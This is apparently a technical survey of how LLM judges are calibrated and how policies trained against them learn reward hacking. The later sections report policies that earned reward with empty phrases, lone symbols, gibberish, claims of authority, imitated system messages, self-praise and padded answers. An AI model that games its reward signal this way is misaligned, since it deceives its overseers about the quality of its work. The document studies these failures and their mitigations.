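Lower scores are better. This judge scores (150 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.21. If it had said 0.75 every time, it would have scored 0.1875. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the gap between the stated 0.9 and the observed 0.75. In general, if an event has probability $p$ and the judge says $q$, the expected score is

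$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The judge can remove the second term by saying $p$, but no choice of number removes the first.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of $-\log q$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-q)$ if it does not. The absolute difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome $y$ is not proper. If an event has a probability of 0.75, an honest forecast has an expected error of 0.375 and a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.25, so a forecaster scores better by exaggerating.

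*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and frequency directly. A program sorts the forecasts into $M$ bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in bin $m$. The judge in the example has an ECE of 0.15.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss mistakes that cancel out within a bin. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.71 to each of 100 answers, of which 79 are right, and 0.79 to each of another 100, of which 71 are right. If all 200 forecasts fall into one bin, the mean confidence and the observed frequency are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0 even though the judge is more confident about the worse group. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore uses the Brier and logarithmic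 scores as its main measures and ECE only as a secondary one.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the Brier scores of 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random.

### Calibrated and useless

A judge that gives each of the 200 answers a score of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same reward to right and wrong answers. With GRPO, every advantage is then 0 and the policy learns nothing. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of whether a solution works. If the judge's score is constant within a group, it adds nothing to the test's ranking.

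The usual measure of ranking ability is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Even a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful reward, because to train the policy, a judge has to distinguish between answers to the same question. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the policy answers 90 per cent of them correctly, while it answers only 20 per cent of the hard ones correctly. A judge that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85. But all the answers in a GRPO group respond to the same question, so they get the same score and every advantage is 0.

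Poor calibration affects GRPO much less. A judge that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 is badly calibrated, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are practically the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. Calibration matters when developers compare a score with something outside the group, such as a threshold for accepting an answer, another reward, or the cost of asking a person.

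Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Developers can fit a curve that maps the judge's scores to observed frequencies, and Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing curve leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, the curve cannot fix a judge's bad rankings. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges for research-level mathematics, two Qwen judges gave most solutions nearly 10 out of 10. Two GPT-OSS judges used more of the scale, and different prompts changed their scores but barely changed their rankings, with correlations above 0.9.

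### A probability needs an event

A developer can check "This plan will pass the tests" by running the tests, but has to decide what would count as success before checking "This step is promising". Until then, adding "with 90 per cent confidence" to the second statement does not help, because nobody can count how often steps described as promising succeed.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the event to be predicted, for a partial solution to a reasoning problem, as the same model reaching the right answer if it continues from that point. The study samples eight continuations of each partial solution and compares the share that succeed with a numeric critic's score. With only eight continuations, each share has a standard error of up to 0.18, so the comparison is informative only over many partial solutions.

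For agents that act over many steps, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses the success of the whole episode as the event to predict. He argues that the correctness of a single step is poorly defined because a task can have many valid routes. As with any value estimate, the right probability for either event depends on the policy that takes the remaining steps.

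When quality is a matter of taste, the event being predicted can be a person's rating. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to match the whole distribution of human ratings instead of a single score. If such a judge gives a probability of 0.3 to a rating of 4, about 30 per cent of raters should give a 4. The probability then predicts how people will rate, and they may all be wrong about the quality.

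### What "likely" means

Written evaluations usually express likelihood in words, and people interpret these words differently. Sherman Kent of the CIA studied the problem systematically decades ago, and a later review by Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. People disagreed especially about "possible", which some placed near 0 per cent and others near 50.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models for the probabilities of eleven expressions and compared the answers with that review. The models ordered the expressions as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They put "possible" at about 51 per cent on average, compared with 37 for people, and tended to give other expressions higher values too. A patient who reads a model's statement that side effects are "unlikely" may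 therefore infer a lower probability than the model associates with the word.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. The average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four smaller models had errors above 26, worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50.

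*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to 12 of 17 expressions of likelihood differed significantly from those given by 123 people in a survey. GPT-4's median probability for "we doubt" also differed by 40 percentage points between English and Chinese prompts.

A model could understand a phrase as people do and still use it for answers that are usually wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* by fitting a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct.

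| Phrase | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

By these figures, an answer with "I think" deserves more trust than one with "very likely". But the values are rough. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have the same value, 0.355, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the values of rare phrases are unstable. The zero for "likely" probably comes from a few wrong answers. The mismatch also appears in other tests, such as school mathematics problems, where people's values for the phrases gave GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, and the fitted values raised it to about 0.6.

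### Four ways to get a probability from a judge

The simplest way to find out how confident a judge is is to ask it, but stated confidence is coarse and usually too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80 and 100 per cent. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, find that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right.

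Another way is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{\text{total probability of tokens that mean yes}}{\text{total probability of tokens that mean yes or no}}$$

at the point where the judge gives its verdict. A judge that writes "yes" may have given it a probability of 0.95 or 0.55, and keeping only the word discards this difference. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, or reveal only those of the 20 most likely tokens.

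The same probabilities can improve numerical scores. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 |

The two answers have the same most likely score, but A has the higher mean. Neither measure gives the probability that one answer outscores the other, which can be calculated from the score distributions. If a program draws one score for each answer from its distribution, A scores higher 61 per cent of the time, B 5 per cent, and the rest are ties.

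*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score, using pairs of answers for which people's preferences were known. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored answers one at a time without writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent.

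The advantage was smaller when the judge wrote its reasoning first. For GPT-4o, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of the score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that committing to one line of argument removes the judge's initial uncertainty. The token probabilities then measure the judge's confidence given that argument, but not whether a different argument would have led to the same verdict.

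Repeated sampling can reveal this uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) samples a model's answer to the same question ten times and uses the share of the most common answer as its confidence. This takes ten times as much compute as a single answer, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time still gets a confidence of 1.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) extend the work on score distributions to several judges. They tested five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best for some combination of judge and dataset. Their method combines the score distributions of six small judges, using weights that depend on the answer, and then computes a score. Across ten test settings, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge in each setting.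 Only the gain over equal weights was statistically significant, though the method also did better than the best single judge across a set of 16 settings. These correlations measure ranking, so they don't show whether the combined scores are calibrated.

### Stated confidence against a numeric predictor

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared judges' stated confidence with numeric predictions from a linear probe on the judge's internal state, using the same verdicts. They fitted the probe by minimising the Brier score. The table gives the ECE for two judges on four tests. In the columns for repeated sampling, confidence is the share of ten verdicts that agree with the majority.

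| Test | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, repeated | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, repeated | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

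The probe was usually better, but it was trained on thousands of verdicts known to be right or wrong, while the judges had not been trained to state their confidence. Its training data also came from the same source as the correctness and preference tests, so JudgeBench and RewardBench are fairer comparisons.

On RewardBench, the probe did worse than stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are right so often on this easy test that their overconfidence looks like good calibration. A judge that always gives a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of 0 on a test where it is right 95 per cent of the time, and 0.30 on one where it is right 65 per cent. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern more generally, with the greatest overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones.

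### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the language model itself to state calibrated confidence. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. The reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$, which simplifies to

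$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best to state a confidence of $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right gives an average reward of 0.49, and one with a 40 per cent chance gives 0.16.

The correctness term and the Brier term are both necessary. With the Brier term alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score also fails, although that score is proper. The absurd answer would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An honest answer would earn more than the absurd one only if its chance of being correct were above about 65 per cent. Damani and colleagues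 prove that the guarantee holds for proper scores whose penalties have a suitable upper limit, but the logarithmic score's penalties have no limit. The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They trained another copy on mathematics. The main numeric baseline was a separate model of the same size, trained to predict whether an ordinarily trained policy's answers were right.

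| Source of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Maths AUROC | Maths Brier | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Separate numeric model | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
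| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

RLCR barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent under ordinary training. The results in the first row are what a model would get by claiming complete certainty every time. A model that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would get a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score could come from learning the base rate. Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that it learned more than the base rate. Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers best but were badly calibrated.

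In mathematics, the separate numeric model ranked answers better than RLCR. RLCR matched it only after a warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, and that version lost accuracy on other kinds of question. But on six datasets not used in the HotpotQA training, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.58 for the numeric model. Training a language model to state its confidence can therefore work about as well as training a numeric predictor, though the two predicted the success of different policies.

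The written analysis contributed less to calibration than the reward did. Removing the analysis raised RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding one to the ordinarily trained model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's probabilities for mutually exclusive answers still often added up to more than 1. Developers can check for this inconsistency without knowing the right answer.

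Hathidara applied the Brier reward to a value estimate, the probability of success that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent stated at every step of an episode. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful episodes, so always stating 0.057 would give a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from learning this base rate.

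The agent did get better at ranking. Over the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, because it recognised earlier which tasks it would fail. Hathidara found no clear improvement in ranking attempts at the same task in ALFWorld, but some in the early steps of another game, TextWorld. Knowing which tasks are hard helps an agent decide when to call for a person, but GRPO depends on telling which attempt at the same task is better.

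In all of these studies, the language model writes its estimate as a number, so they don't test the calibration of evaluations in prose, such as those in Natural Language Reinforcement Learning. Hong and colleagues compared a text critic with a numeric one on the same tasks, but they measured explained variance, which does not isolate calibration.

### When the policy's answers change

A judge's calibration depends on which answers it scores. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 both to careful solutions, of which 95 per cent are right, and to confident bluffs, of which 45 per cent are right. If nine in ten answers are careful solutions, 90 per cent are right overall and the judge is perfectly calibrated on them. If training changes the policy so that half the answers are bluffs, only 70 per cent are right, but the judge still gives them 0.9.

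Training can push the policy in this direction. On a hard question, the judge might give an honest attempt 0.4 and a bluff 0.9, so GRPO reinforces the bluff. The judge would stay calibrated if training changed only how many answers got each score, but calibration fails when training changes which answers get 0.9. Improvement in the policy can also upset calibration, since a judge that always gives 0.75 becomes underconfident once 90 per cent of the answers are right.

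Afrin and Shihab measured how well corrections to a judge's confidence carry over between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summarisation. With eight small judges, a standard two-parameter correction fitted on one task worsened the Brier score on another in 34 per cent of cases. A one-parameter correction fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task worsened it in only 9 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, a correction from another task worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while one fitted on 16 new labels improved it by 0.052. Ordinary differences between tasks were enough to upset calibration, since none of the answers came from a policy trained against the judge.

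*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) uses a verifier's estimate of success to decide when a model should rewrite part of its answer. The paper tests these estimates on answers from the original policy and states that this does not show they are calibrated once rewriting begins. It also warns that a calibration correction fitted to all stages of an answer together may be wrong at individual stages.

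Developers can't solve this problem by studying the new answers and scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two situations in which the answers and the judge's scores look identical, but 25 per cent of the answers are right in one and 75 per cent in the other. Any method without new labels must give the same probability in both, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Developers therefore need to label some of the current policy's answers from time to time during training. If there is a way to establish which answers are right, about 100 answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are enough to measure their true success rate with a standard error of 0.03.

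## What happens when a model is trained against an LLM judge

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how accurate it will be during training, because training changes the answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is an empty phrase that the judge always accepts. The phrase lowers the judge's measured accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. But it gets a higher reward than the average answer, so training makes it more common, and 13 doublings would raise its share from one answer in 10,000 to about eight in ten.

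### Accurate judges that accept nothing as an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, only had to compare each answer with a reference solution. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became phrases that announce a solution without giving one, but the judge kept rewarding them.

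They then tested a range of judges on ten responses that had no content and were either phrases of this kind or single punctuation marks. The table shows how often judges accepted these responses across five sets of questions, alongside their accuracy on VerifyBench, which tests judges on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) | Empty responses accepted, average (%) | Empty responses accepted, worst case (%) |
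|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |

Qwen2.5-72B judges ordinary answers as accurately as GPT-4o but accepts more than four times as many empty ones. The smaller Qwen model is less accurate than Qwen2.5-72B but accepts far fewer empty answers.

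Making a judge more accurate can make it less safe to train against. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check mathematical answers that a rule-based program had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model accepted from 49 to 62 per cent, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68 to 73 per cent. But after about 450 iterations, a policy trained against this judge began to submit single symbols or long strings of gibberish. The reward jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The best policy from this run averaged 55.6 per cent on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 per cent for a policy trained against the original model.

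### The overoptimization curve

The problem is older than judges that write text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it with numeric reward models. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers replaced human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

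The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence under the root measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the initial policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. At $e$ times that distance, about 2.7 times as far out, all the improvement has gone.

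Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ falls from $\alpha/3$ to $\alpha/4$, the peak is 2.7 times as far out and about twice as high. A better reward model therefore delays the decline, but the formula still predicts one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clear law for the amount of preference data.

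Random errors alone would not produce this curve. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with high scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the measured gain is real, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the scorer's errors must get worse on the kinds of answers that optimization pushes the policy toward.

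### Which flaw a policy finds first

The original judge in Huang and colleagues' study also accepted about 24 per cent of answers that consisted of bare symbols, yet the policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the pattern's *exposure*:

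$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, which was 256. The *propensity* $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Both can be measured before training.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of answers that contain no real mathematics, such as lone symbols and bare claims to be correct. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge's verdict was its only reward. A rule-based program checked the answers separately.

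Without intervention, this policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so the researchers trained it to produce them more often. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, with a different percentage in each of three versions of the policy. The policy's propensity to produce a pattern therefore changed from version to version, while each judge's false-positive rate for that pattern stayed the same.

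The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each trained all three versions on both hard and easy problems, for a total of 24 runs. The other three judges added nine runs on hard problems, and the last three runs had no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of wrong but accepted answers that followed it rose by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

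The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five runs it had the highest value of neither.

Six more runs tested the product directly, each with only two planted patterns. The table shows two of these runs, which used the same judge.

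| Run | Pattern | Propensity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Empty explanation | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Empty explanation | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | Imitation of a system message | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | No |

Ranking the patterns by exposure identified the right one in all six runs. Ranking by false-positive rate would have been wrong in the first run, and ranking by propensity would have been wrong in the second.

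Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts, because doubling the rate of rewards halves the time it takes to collect a given number of them. For the first run in the table, Lyu and colleagues predicted that exploitation would start at step 82, with a 90 per cent range from 44 to 153, and it started at step 60.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over simpler measures in predicting whether the policy exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.379, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges. The exact figure matters little, because accuracy is the same for every pattern in a run and the comparison covers only four judges.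 But the results for the two judges from Huang and colleagues' study matched the earlier ones. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, which had an accuracy of 97.9 per cent, in all three runs on hard problems, and the original, which had an accuracy of 93.3 per cent, in one.

### Why hard problems are dangerous

The policy never exploited the judge on easy problems. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, it exploited the judge on the hard set.

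The GRPO formula helps to explain this. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers to a problem, with a reward of 1 for each. The mean reward is $q$. The sample variance, which divides by seven instead of eight, is $8q(1-q)/7$. An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only accepted one in its group, so the update reinforces it more than four times as strongly as it would if six had been accepted.

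The difference in the experiments was smaller but still large. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of answers to easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would reduce this ratio only to about 2.2.

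On average, training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern can therefore become less common on easy problems, where the judge accepts more answers. For example, a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61 per cent becomes more common when the judge accepts 20 per cent of all answers, but not when it accepts 64 per cent.

By the same rule, exposure predicts which flaw the policy will exploit first, but not necessarily which one will dominate in the end. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it. A second pattern displaced the first in three of the six runs with two planted patterns.

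The main limitation of these results is that the patterns were planted. The natural exposure of every pattern was below 0.03, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. The three runs without planting showed no exploitation. The study therefore shows what happens once a policy produces a pattern often enough, but not how a policy comes to do so. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed happened without deliberate planting. The study also covers only one small policy, 300 training steps and a list of known patterns, and its hard and easy problems came partly from different sources. A larger policy may produce exploits that nobody has listed.

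### Rubrics as targets

On open-ended tasks, the judge often scores answers against a rubric, and nobody knows the correct scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by building a known flaw into the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a certain word. They trained the policy only on the total, so they could use the ordinary score as a reference.

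They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks with four features each. In six of the eight settings, the total kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The table shows when this began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
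|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health advice | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Features that often accompany good answers spread early, probably because training reinforces them along with the answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two features were too rare for the policy to discover, which would fit the idea of exposure.

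The policies also got worse at the task. On a health advice benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the ordinary score, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The judge's flaws were deliberate and the bonus was large, so the experiment does not show how quickly a policy would find flaws that occur naturally.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring flaws in judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 iterations, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of those credits that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak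 judge but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger one.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug but not the required dose. They also credited points that an answer only implied, and accepted related ideas in place of the right ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a second problem, in the rubrics, that a perfect judge would not have solved. They had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

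About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9 per cent depended on avoiding faults or being correct. The facts an answer should mention are easy to list, unlike the ways it might mislead, which nobody can list in full. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so no criterion was rewarded every time. They used the same selection for all answers to a prompt to keep the scores comparable. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps when the full rubric was used, compared with 16.4 points when half of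 the criteria were removed. The peaks were about the same, so the method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it.

### Restraining the policy

A *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point by reducing the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between them. This should help if the judge's errors get worse as the policy moves away. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

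Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restraint. They argue that an exploit is often a narrow peak in the reward. A wrong answer with just the right odd formatting may fool the judge, while a slightly different version fails. A good answer should still earn its reward when the wording changes. They therefore maximise

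$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{R}\right] - \gamma \left\| \nabla_\phi J \right\|^2$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the judge's reward, $J$ its expected value and $\nabla_\phi J$ the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters $\phi$. The second term penalises places where a small change in the parameters changes the expected reward a lot. To estimate its effect, a program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This more than doubles the time for an update, but generating the answers takes far longer than either.

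The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems. The judge was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that had access to the right answers. The last column shows accuracy when a fixed check replaced the judge in training.

| Training | 0.5B policy, LLM judge (%) | 1.5B policy, LLM judge (%) | 1.5B policy, fixed check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 20.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
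| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

Training against the judge without any restraint almost destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty clearly helped, in contrast to Gao and colleagues' findings, and gradient regularization helped more. Even so, training against the fixed check with no restraint gave better results than training against the judge with the best restraint.

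Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead a policy to an exploit that is wide and flat. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that such exploits exist, since their 72B judge accepted most of the ten empty responses more than half the time. A policy could therefore vary its wording freely and still earn the reward. Gradient regularization may do little to stop a policy from exploiting a judge with that flaw.

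### Stronger and retrained judges

Retraining a judge can largely stop it from accepting empty responses. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted 0.1 per cent of empty responses on average, and its agreement with people remained high. But training on the ordinary examples alone reduced the rate from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning, however, made their judge easier to fool with most kinds of empty answer, so retraining helps only if the judge learns the right distinction from the examples.

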